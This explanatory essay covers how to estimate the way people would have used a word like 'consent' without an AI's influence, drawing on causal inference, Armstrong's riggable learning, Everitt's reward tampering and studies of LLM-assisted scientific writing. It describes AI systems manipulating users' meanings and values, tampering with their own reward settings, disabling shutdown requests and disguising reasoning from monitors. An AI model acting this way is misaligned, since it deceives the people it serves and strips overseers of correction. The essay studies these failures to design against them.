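# Estimating how people would have used a concept without the AI, from data the AI has shaped

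## What counterfactual usage is and why the record does not show it

Counterfactual usage is the set of cases people would have applied a word to if an AI had not influenced them. The idea comes up in proposals for giving AI systems their goals. An AI that may act only with people's consent, for example, needs an account of what counts as consent, but nobody has a written definition that settles every case. Some proposals therefore define the word in the goal as whatever people mean by it. Once the AI talks to a large part of the population, though, it can change what people mean, and these proposals then appeal to how people would have used the word without it. No record contains that usage, so someone has to estimate it from data the AI has already shaped.

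### Defining a goal by what people mean

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why a speaker can rely on other people for the meaning of a word. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches because other English speakers knew the difference. Similarly, many people wear gold rings but few can test the metal, so the community as a whole settles what the word "gold" applies to. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor, and later philosophers mostly call it deference.

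A deferential definition applies this idea to an AI by defining a goal term as whatever certain people mean by it. The designer then does not need to know exactly what counts as "consent", just as Putnam did not need to know botany. The goal also covers cases the designer never thought of, provided those people have a view on them.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, distinguish two kinds of deference. They discuss humans who want to borrow words from an AI, but the distinction also applies to an AI that borrows words from humans. In semantic deference, "whatever they mean" is itself part of the word's meaning. In metasemantic deference, the other speakers' meaning fixes which property the word stands for, and the deference then plays no further role. Semantic deference is the easy choice for someone writing a goal because it requires only a stipulation.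 But a goal written this way can change whenever the speakers' meaning changes, including when the AI caused the change.

### The reason to shift what people mean

Suppose an AI that handles purchases may complete one only if the customer consents, where "consent" means what speakers mean by it. The AI may treat a one-tap agreement, in which a person presses a single button under terms they have not read, as consent if at least 50% of speakers would call it that. In this invented example, 40% of speakers do before deployment, and 70% do five years later. The AI completes more purchases when taps count, so it has an incentive to raise the figure from 40% to 50%, and it can influence how customers use the word because it talks to them all day.

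*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gave an early statement of the problem. An agent that follows its current values while still learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in terms of training, where an agent that pursues a goal while learning it from people has a motive to influence their answers.

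This can happen without the AI planning it. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing those preferences, even if no one intends it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a case involving consent: users agree to actions they would once have refused because they have come to trust the system, and the system's optimisation built that trust because trusting users are easier to assist. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the general pattern "performative target shift", meaning that an AI's actions change the values people later judge it by.

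*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a conversation can move judgements of this kind. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, for example a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and four others with a neutral chatbot. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the high ratings fell on average from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the talk and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had low ratings to push, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings in the neutral condition did not change significantly, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

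One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people are asked a second time. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they controlled poorly for this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out the drift as an explanation. The sample was also small, young and recruited through one university. Still, calling an act immoral is close to applying the word "immoral" to it, so the result bears fairly directly on usage.

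### Why not just freeze the word?

One way to remove the incentive is to fix the meaning on the day of deployment. In the example, the usage figure would stay at 40% permanently and a tap would never count. But people also change their usage for reasons of their own. Großmann points to views on gender and acceptable speech that were common decades ago and that many people now reject. A frozen definition would hold the AI to the older view.

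Counterfactual usage is how people would have used a concept without the AI. Relying on it is an attempt to count the changes in usage that people would have made anyway while excluding those the AI caused. The rule becomes that the AI may act only if at least 50% of speakers would have applied "consent" to a one-tap agreement without the AI. The AI then gains nothing by persuading people, since its actions cannot alter what would have happened in its absence. Armstrong and colleagues call this property uninfluenceable learning. The rule needs a default policy, meaning the fixed behaviour that the counterfactual assigns to the AI, such as staying off. It also needs an estimate of the share of speakers who would have applied the word under that policy, which the surveys do not supply.

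### One equation, two unknowns

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. A unit u, such as a person, a classroom or a whole population, has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) if it receives some treatment and Y_c(u) if it does not. The effect of the treatment is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), which nobody can observe because nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. In Holland's example, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and no one can see the score the same pupil would have earned that year on the old one. In the consent example, the unit is the population of speakers and the treatment is the AI. Y_t is 70%, and Y_c is the figure the rule requires.

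Let d be the unaided drift over the five years and a the AI's effect, both in percentage points, and suppose for simplicity that they add. The surveys give one equation:

40 + d + a = 70

Counterfactual usage is 40 + d, where d is the rise in percentage points that would have happened without the AI. The AI caused a further rise, a. On a "drift model", banking apps were already loosening the word, so d is 15 and a is 15. Without the AI, 55% of speakers would have called a tap consent, so the AI may act. On a "persuasion model", d is 5 and a is 25, so counterfactual usage is 45% and the AI may not act. Both models yield the 70% that the survey found, so we can't use the survey to choose between them.

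A quantity is identified if all models that fit all possible data of a given kind equally well give the same value for it. Counterfactual usage is not identified here. Surveying a million speakers would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but the two models' answers would remain just as far apart. A different kind of data, or an assumption, could help.

Suppose we can establish only that unaided drift was between 0 and 20 points. Counterfactual usage then lies between 40% and 60%. This range is the identified set, meaning all the values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The 50% threshold falls inside it, so the rule gives no answer. Tighter assumptions could produce one, since drift of 0 to 8 points would put the whole set below 50% and drift of 12 to 20 points would put it above. Whoever sets the bounds on d can therefore determine whether the AI may act, which is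 a problem if the AI does the estimating.

Holland described two general ways around the fundamental problem. One, the scientific solution, assumes that something stays constant, as when an experimenter trusts a piece of equipment to give the same reading today as last week. Here that means assuming usage would have stayed at 40%. The history of language makes this hard to accept as a general rule. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives the example of "nice", which went from "foolish" to "pleasant", and lists cultural change, technology and contact between languages among the causes of such shifts. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) cites "awful", which once meant "full of awe". These examples don't show how far the usage of a word like "consent" moves in five years, and it might hardly move at all.

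### Comparing people who use the AI with people who do not

The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on each unit, by exposing some units to the treatment and not others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one speaker in five never uses the AI.

| Group | Share of speakers | Apply "consent" to a tap before deployment | Five years later | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
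| Users | 80% | 42.5% | 75% | 32.5 |
| Non-users | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 70% | 30 |

The non-users' 50% would just meet the threshold, but it is not a reliable estimate of everyone's usage without the AI, because the non-users were stricter before the AI arrived. Perhaps a general wariness of apps keeps them away from the AI and also makes them reluctant to call a tap consent. Such wariness would be a confounder, something other than the AI that also changes usage and can hide the AI's effect or be mistaken for it. One correction is to compare rises instead of levels. If everyone's usage would have risen by 20 points without the AI, as the non-users' did, counterfactual usage is 60%.

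Another possible confounder is that one-tap agreements became common over those five years for reasons unrelated to the AI, since how common a thing is affects where people draw the line around it. The introduction to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes the usual finding, that people become more reluctant to say they see a target when it is rare, and an experiment by Levari and colleagues that found the opposite. This research used tasks such as spotting targets in images, so it may not apply to words. Even if it does, the direction of the effect on "consent" is uncertain.

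The AI can also influence people who had no contact with it through people who did, which is called interference. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, distinguish three routes, all plausible here. In direct interference, a non-user reads a message that the AI drafted for a friend. In contagion, the friend starts calling a tap "consent" and the non-user picks up the habit. Allocational interference would occur if the AI steered its users into particular online groups, where members then influenced one another. If interference caused the non-users' entire 20-point rise, unaided drift was zero and counterfactual usage is 40%. The same table is therefore consistent with any counterfactual usage from 40% to 60%, depending on how much of that rise came from interference.

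Statisticians can often handle interference by assuming that it stays within separate blocks, such as households or towns, and comparing the blocks. Ogburn and VanderWeele note that the effective sample size is then the number of blocks. A language community whose members all talk to one another, directly or through others, is a single block, so a study of a widely used AI may have an effective sample size of one.

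### What can still be tested

Some guesses about counterfactual usage are better than others, even though nobody can observe it, because any model that produces a guess also predicts things people can observe, including usage in earlier years and in groups the AI never reached.

The drift model needs drift of 3 points a year, or 15 over five years, and the persuasion model needs 1 point a year. If each assumes that drift continued at its earlier pace, the drift model implies that about 25% of speakers called a tap "consent" five years before deployment, and the persuasion model implies about 35%. An old survey showing 36% would count against the drift model. Its defender could reply that a new phone sped up drift in the year the AI arrived, but then usage should also have changed faster in a country that got the phone and not the AI. No survey can check whether the old pattern would have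 continued after deployment without the AI. Holland says that both of his solutions rest on untestable assumptions. Tests can rule out models and so shrink the identified set, but they can't shrink it to a single point without such assumptions.

Researchers can also check a measurement method with a placebo test, which runs the method where the true effect is known to be zero to see how large an effect it reports. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. According to the *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018), Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested this claim and another proposed law on text in which no change should appear. One control collection mixed text from all periods, and another consisted of 30 samples from the single year 1999. The reported effects largely disappeared or became much smaller.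 Even the 1999 samples gave a change score above zero. Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that, for one common way of representing words, random sampling alone makes rare words look less stable than frequent ones.

That result is a reason not to confuse usage with frequency. Usage is which cases people apply a word to, and frequency is how often they say it. An AI that mentions consent in every conversation could double the word's frequency without persuading anyone that a tap counts as consent. People could also start applying the word to new cases without saying it more often. Broader usage and higher frequency do tend to go together, and *German in Flux* (2017) gives the natural reason that a word covering more things should come up more often. But a word count is weak evidence about usage, and *Slangvolution* (2022) notes that frequency distorts even the measures designed to track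 meaning.

Asking people directly is also unreliable, because their answers can depend on the order of the questions. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Only 36% agreed, but 73% did when the question followed one about American journalists in the Soviet Union. That 37-point difference is larger than the 30-point rise in the consent example, so the surveys before and after deployment would have to match down to the order of the questions.

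## Learning a goal from what a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues model an AI that learns its goal from people as a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine and resolves to become whatever a parent recommends. The parents may disagree, so the child can ask whichever one will give the more convenient answer. To prevent this, they make the goal depend on what a parent would have said if the child had followed a policy fixed in advance. The parent's hypothetical answer is counterfactual usage on a small scale, with one parent in place of a population of speakers.

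### When a learner can choose its own goal

The agent takes actions and receives observations, and a history is the full sequence of both. An environment gives the probability of each observation after each action, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward function scores every complete history. The agent does not know which reward function is correct, so it also needs a learning process, ρ, which gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h. In the example, ρ puts probability 1 on the reward function for whichever career the parent names. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so an agent that ends up with the banker reward function scores 10, and one that ends up with the doctor reward function scores 1.

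Whether the child can cheat depends on what it believes about its parents. Suppose it knows that its mother will say "banker", a goal worth 10, and its father "doctor", a goal worth 1. It can then choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. In one variant, the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career follows. It still asks her, because it expects 9 points from asking her and 1 from asking its father, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under either goal.

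Now suppose the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so no choice shifts the average, and the process is unriggable. The child's choice can still decide its goal, because in the worlds where the parents disagree it becomes a banker or a doctor depending on whom it asked. An agent can exploit this kind of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white in a chess game and has the goal that white wins, or plays black and has the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the pieces. Each goal keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent benefits from swapping because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

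Uninfluenceable learning rules this out as well. The reward function then depends only on the environment, which the agent cannot change, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. If the child believes that its parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was there all along. In symbols, ρ is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

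where ξ is the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs about the environment before it has observed anything, P(μ | h, ξ) is its belief in environment μ after history h, and η is a table that assigns reward functions to environments. No such table exists when all four combinations are equally likely. An agent that hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, so the table would have to assign banking to the world where she says "banker" and the father says "doctor". An agent that hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so the table would have to assign medicine to that same world.

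### The envelope

Suppose we tell a new agent to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. Its goal is a fact about the past, so the agent cannot influence it. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. We could instead tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had not turned the agent on. It can still write in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

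Armstrong and colleagues show that the same move works on any learning process. The designer chooses a default policy π and defines a new table η_π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The last factor, P(R | h, ρ), is the probability that the original learning process settles on R given a history h. The factor P(h | π, μ) is the probability of h if the agent followed the default policy in environment μ. Summing over all complete histories gives the probability that the original process would have settled on R in that environment under the default policy. The agent's real actions do not appear in the formula and matter only for finding out which environment the agent is in. Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI, can count as a version of the same construction.

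In the consent example, the default policy is staying off, h is five years without the AI that end in a survey, and ρ takes the definition of "consent" from the survey. The formula gives 55% in an environment where the drift model is true and 45% in one where the persuasion model is true. The agent still has to work out which of these environments it is in.

### The gridworld

To compare the two kinds of agent, Armstrong and colleagues put the child on a grid of four squares by three. The father stands one square west of the child and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that asks nobody gets the average of the two reward functions. The default policy is to walk east three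 times, reaching the mother and then a wall, where the episode ends, so the right career is the one the mother would name.

A standard agent uses the original learning process, and a counterfactual agent uses the converted one. The researchers trained both by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and ran every set-up 1,000 times. The table shows the rewards of the policies the agents learned.

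| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the two agents differ only in how far they walk. Both know what she will say, and the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent's learning process gives it the banker reward function only after she has spoken, so it walks to her and back first, which takes four more turns. It gets the right career only because the mother's answer happens to be the one that yields more reward. If she were going to say "doctor"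 and the father "banker", the standard agent would, by the same arithmetic, ask the father, expecting a reward of 9.7 but truly earning −0.3, while the counterfactual agent would earn 0.9.

When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent does badly because it avoids asking them. Without asking, it expects to get half the money's value, 5, minus the penalty for one turn. If it asked, it would have to settle for the stethoscope. So it takes the money and earns −0.1 by the mother's standard.

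When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. His answer matches the mother's half the time, and the agent then earns 5.2 on average. Otherwise it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes two more turns to reach the mother and earns 5.0. If it believes the parents always agree, it asks the father instead, because his answer then reveals hers.

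The true rewards depend on the decision to treat the mother's word as correct. If the father's word counted instead, and all four combinations were equally likely, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and an agent that consulted the mother would earn 2.25. So the gap between 5.0 and 2.45 mostly reflects whose answer the designers chose. The gap between 0.9 and −0.1 is stronger evidence, because both parents agree there and the standard agent still pursues the money.

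The choice of default policy also matters because staying off would not work in the gridworld. Nobody would ask a parent anything, so the reward function would remain an even mixture and the counterfactual agent would head for the money whatever its parents think. In the envelope story someone writes without being asked, and speakers likewise use the word "consent" whether or not the AI is on. But with the AI off, they would say little about cases that exist only because of it, such as whether a standing instruction to a purchasing assistant counts as consent to each purchase.

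### What the agent must already believe

The counterfactual agent that earns 9.9 never has to estimate what the mother would say, because its prior contains the answer. Whether a learning process is riggable, unriggable or uninfluenceable also depends on the prior. The same rule, "do what the parent you asked says", was each of these under a different prior. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is a larger set of environments, and a prior over it, for which an uninfluenceable process gives the same reward function on average. When all four combinations are equally likely, the table that achieves this assigns strange blends to some worlds, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

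The label also applies when the agent's beliefs are false. Suppose an agent is sure its parents agree, but the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It asks the father, hears "doctor", fetches the stethoscope and earns −0.3 by the mother's standard. Its choice of parent determined its goal, but it had no motive to exploit this because it believed the choice made no difference.

Bayes' rule shows what the prior does in the envelope case. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the parent would have written "banker" and a 70% chance of "doctor". It writes "banker" in the envelope itself and then reads it. The probability of reading "banker" is 1 whichever word the parent would have written, so

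P(parent would have written "banker" | envelope says "banker") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3

The posterior equals the prior. The agent's decision to write doesn't change this, because its policy chooses actions from the history alone, so the probability of that choice is the same in every environment and cancels. Writing in the envelope therefore gains the agent nothing, and it destroys evidence. If the agent had left the envelope alone, the word "banker" would have had probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and reading it would have settled the question.

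Persuasion is harder to handle than forgery. Suppose the agent talks to the parent first. After the talk, a parent who would have written "banker" does so 90% of the time, and a parent who would have written "doctor" writes "banker" 60% of the time. If the agent knows these figures and starts with a 30% probability that the parent would have written "banker" without the talk, reading "banker" raises that probability to 39% and reading "doctor" lowers it to about 10%. The average, weighted by how often each word turns up, is still 30%, so persuasion makes the evidence less informative but doesn't bias the agent's estimate.

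But suppose the agent wrongly assumes that parents write their unaided view 95% of the time, whatever it has said to them. Reading "banker" now raises its estimate to 89%, and its average estimate after a persuasive talk is 62%. The agent has no reason to plan such a talk, because its model predicts that its estimate will average 30% afterward. But if it has one for some other reason, its estimate roughly doubles on average.

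### Two copies of the world

An agent could avoid that error if it learned from experience how its actions affect what people say. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines when that is possible. It distinguishes the reward function the user intends from the implemented one, which is the program that currently scores the agent and can be updated by the user. The paper's counterfactual agent maximises the implemented reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy.

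Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most quantities. One copy holds the actual actions, the actual states of the world and the reward function as the user actually updates it. The other holds the states and updates that would have occurred under the safe policy. The agent's reward at each moment combines the actual state with the counterfactual reward function. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. No arrow leads from the actions into the counterfactual copy. The actual updates do lie on such paths, but every path from them to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, so they are useful to the agent only as information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only motive to influence the actual updates is to make them more informative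 about the counterfactual ones. They add that this motive can also be harmful, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force.

The conclusion assumes that the reward function does not itself affect the world, carries no information about how the world will develop, and scores only states of the world. The first assumption is doubtful for a word like "consent", because how people use the word affects what they do. Someone who thinks of a tap as consent probably taps more readily, so a purchasing AI could gain from shifting people's usage even if the shift didn't change its goal.

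Even when the AI doesn't change how people use a concept, it can have reasons to change people in other ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* analyses an objective that scores each moment by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. The objective therefore rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however unhappy he becomes. Similarly, an AI that defines "consent" as people would have without its influence still has reason to wear customers down until they consent in that sense.

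### Mechanisms that must stay the same

Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual agent with one that treats the user's intended goal as a hidden fact and infers it directly. Direct learning requires a likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback given each possible intended goal. The intended goal never appears in the data, so a designer has to write the likelihood down. One common choice assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones, which does not hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

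The counterfactual agent's task is easier in one respect, because it can watch people make the kind of update it needs to predict. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn what would have happened if the reward function results from "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" that work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy. This is a cross-world assumption, which links what happened to what would have happened instead. In their test case, an agent can push rocks or diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function at first wrongly favours rocks, and a user corrects this when the agent visits. The agent can also change the settings itself. A standard agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. The counterfactual agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, so it predicts that its reward function would favour diamonds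 if it followed a safe policy of going to the user and staying there, and it collects diamonds.

The pseudocode for this agent takes as input a prior over the intended reward function and a model of how the user's updates depend on that function. The agent infers the intended function from the actual history by Bayes' rule, then simulates the updates a user with that intention would have made under the safe policy. So a designer, or some earlier learning, still has to provide the starting beliefs.

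The stability condition holds when the AI changes what people see but not how they judge it. In another invented example, people call 70% of taps consent when the terms fit on one screen and 20% when the terms run to several pages. Without the AI, half of all taps would come with short terms, so people would call 45% of taps consent. If the AI shortens terms so that 90% of taps come with short ones, the figure rises to 65%. An agent that has learned the rates of 70% and 20% can apply them to the mix of terms there would have been without the AI and recover the 45%.

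Suppose the terms stay as they were, but people care less about length after years of letting the AI deal with fine print. They call 60% of taps with long terms consent instead of 20%. The overall figure is again 65%, and adjusting to the old mix of terms changes nothing because the mix is the same. The agent therefore estimates 65% when the truth is 45%. With a threshold of 50%, this error gives the AI permission it should not have. The chatbot study by Teng and colleagues is some evidence that changes of this kind can last, although its participants may just have remembered the arguments.

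With surveys from before deployment, the agent could tell that judgements about long terms have changed, but not how much of the change the AI caused. It could instead look for a stable pattern in how exposure to an AI changes people's judgement. If exposure affects everyone in the same way, the agent could learn that effect by comparing people with different amounts of exposure, then work out how people would have judged without any. This requires people whom the AI has hardly reached, and there are few of them if the AI is widely used.

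*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which an observer infers the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act on them. It assumes that the learner improves in one of two regular ways, proves guarantees for some inference methods, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. So a person's behaviour need not be constant, provided it changes in a known pattern. However, the learner in the paper has the same reward function throughout, whereas an AI that changes how people judge consent may change the preferences the observer is trying to infer.

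### Corrections the agent would ignore

People are sometimes right to change their minds because of an AI. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if people would not have made that update under the safe policy. Suppose the purchasing AI relies on taps, and thousands of customers find charges they never meant to accept and conclude that a tap is not consent. Without the AI, they would not have had this experience, and 55% of them would have gone on calling a tap consent. Under the counterfactual rule, the AI may continue relying on taps, because the rule discards everything the AI caused, including what people learned from its mistakes.

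If the default policy is for the AI to stay off, nobody in the counterfactual world would have reason to complain about its conduct, so the rule leaves out most of the corrections that its conduct would prompt. A default policy of modest activity would give people in that world some experience of the AI, but would also expose them to some of its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also notes that an AI with such an objective would not try to help people improve on the preferences they would have developed without it.

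Everitt and colleagues propose letting the user override the learning process. They build on agents that choose each action as if their present reward function would govern all their later actions. Such an agent neither resists nor seeks changes to its reward function. If it treats changes to its whole learning process the same way, the user can replace the counterfactual process with one that outputs the current reward function, and the agent will not resist. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "parent". Both can be right, but then the process as a whole would be riggable, and safety would depend on the agent not planning around the changes.

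*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes another way to build an agent that accepts updates. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking one. The agent's reward for each action is then the value it predicts the action would have had under the original goal if it had refused all updates. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can detour to a button that disables such requests. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes. The method worked in gridworlds, and a version written into language models' prompts sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

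Hudson's construction applies to nearly any goal, so it could be used with a counterfactual one. Customers with a grievance would then have a channel for telling the AI that a tap is not consent, regardless of what people would have said without the AI. But if years of using the AI have persuaded the people who control the channel that a tap is consent, the AI will accept that update too.

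## Words in scientific abstracts, projected from the years before ChatGPT

The gridworld's designers gave the agents their beliefs about what a parent would have said. Elsewhere, people have to infer from records what someone would have said, and researchers who study scientific writing have done this on a large scale. They extend the trend of earlier years to estimate how often a word would have appeared in papers without ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and similar language models. They measure only word frequency, so their results don't show what anyone means by "consent". But the inference has the same form, and millions of dated abstracts let researchers test it far more thoroughly than a few surveys would.

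### A line through 2021 and 2022

The method comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied it to 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, published from 2010 to 2024. For each word and year they computed a frequency p, the share of that year's abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then projected the frequency for 2024 from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

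q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula starts from the 2022 frequency and adds the rise from 2021 to 2022 twice, once for 2023 and once for 2024. If the word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, the formula keeps the 2022 level. The gap, p − q, and the ratio, p / q, then measure the surplus, where p is the observed frequency and q is the projected one.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) reports that the word "comprehensive" appeared in the full text of 21.3% of articles from the publisher MDPI in 2021, 22.9% in 2022 and 46.0% in 2024. If the share had kept rising by 1.6 percentage points a year, as it did from 2021 to 2022, it would have reached 26.1% in 2024 (22.9 + 2 × 1.6). The actual share was 19.9 percentage points higher, or about 1.8 times the projection.

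The gap between a word's actual and projected frequency is useful for finding common words, and the ratio between them is useful for finding rare ones. In the PubMed abstracts, "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected.

Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on every year from 2013, which shows what ordinary change looks like. Between 2013 and 2019 no word had a gap above one point, although "ebola" and "zika" reached high ratios around the time of those epidemics. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words related to its subject matter, like "respiratory", while nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic, like "intricate" and "notably". A new research topic would not make authors in every field write "notably", which is the main reason to suspect language models.

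The pandemic also shows that projection can fail. A line through the word frequencies of 2018 and 2019 forecast the vocabulary of 2021 poorly, and the earlier data could not have shown that it would.

### From a gap to a share of papers

Each abstract counts once, however often it repeats "potential". If the word's surplus of 5.2 percentage points comes only from abstracts that a language model wrote or edited, those abstracts make up at least 5.2% of the total. The true share can be higher, because models also write abstracts without the word.

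Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set catches more of those that models processed than counting a single word does. Kobak and colleagues used one set of 291 rarer style words, which gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", which gave 13.4. From the average, they concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, had data only to June 2024 and put the lower bound at 10%.

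The argument depends on two assumptions. The trend assumption is that word frequencies would have followed the old trend without language models. The attribution assumption is that surplus words occur only in texts a model has processed.

Other studies treat the earlier trend differently. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, took the largest yearly growth a group of words had shown before 2023 and assumed it would have repeated in both following years. As a control, Gray applied the same calculation to "red", "blue" and "yellow" and found a surplus of only 0.6% of papers. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, fitted a line to 2010–2022 to pick out the marker words, but measured the final gap against the 2022 level. They note that many of these words were already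 becoming more common, so part of the gap is probably ordinary drift in usage. For "comprehensive" in the MDPI articles, a flat 2022 baseline would raise the gap from 19.9 to 23.1 points.

The largest estimates come from a follow-up by part of the original team. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers and a line fitted to 2018–2022. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write, h the frequency of a word in unaided writing and m its frequency in model-assisted writing. The observed frequency p is a mixture of the two:

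p = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (p − h) / (m − h) ≥ (p − h) / (1 − h)

Nobody knows m, but it cannot exceed 1, which gives the inequality on the right. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against a projected 33%, a gap of 17 points. The sharper bound is 17/67, or about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for the set of marker words that gives the highest bound, excluding sets that gave unstable results. With the best sets, nearly every paper contains at least one of the words, so m is close to 1, and they treat the bound as an estimate of β itself.

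| Study | Texts | Frequency expected without models | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Line through 2021 and 2022 | at least 13.5% | – |
| Gray | Full texts, all fields | Largest earlier growth, repeated | over 10% | – |
| Sanger and Maurer | Civil engineering abstracts | 2022 level | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Line through 2018–2022 | 31% | 53% |
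| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical full texts | Line through 2018–2022 | 52% | 77% |

The full-text figure for December 2025 alone was 89%. A paper counts if a model wrote or edited any part of it, so the figure is higher for full texts than for abstracts.

Unlike the plain gap, the sharper bound assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have written like everyone else, so it can be too high. Suppose half of all authors never use a model and put some word in 60% of their abstracts. The other half would have put it in 20%, but they all use a model that puts it in every abstract. The projection is then 40% and the observed frequency 80%. The plain gap of 40 points is a correct lower bound on the true share of 50%, but the sharper formula gives 40/60, or 67%.

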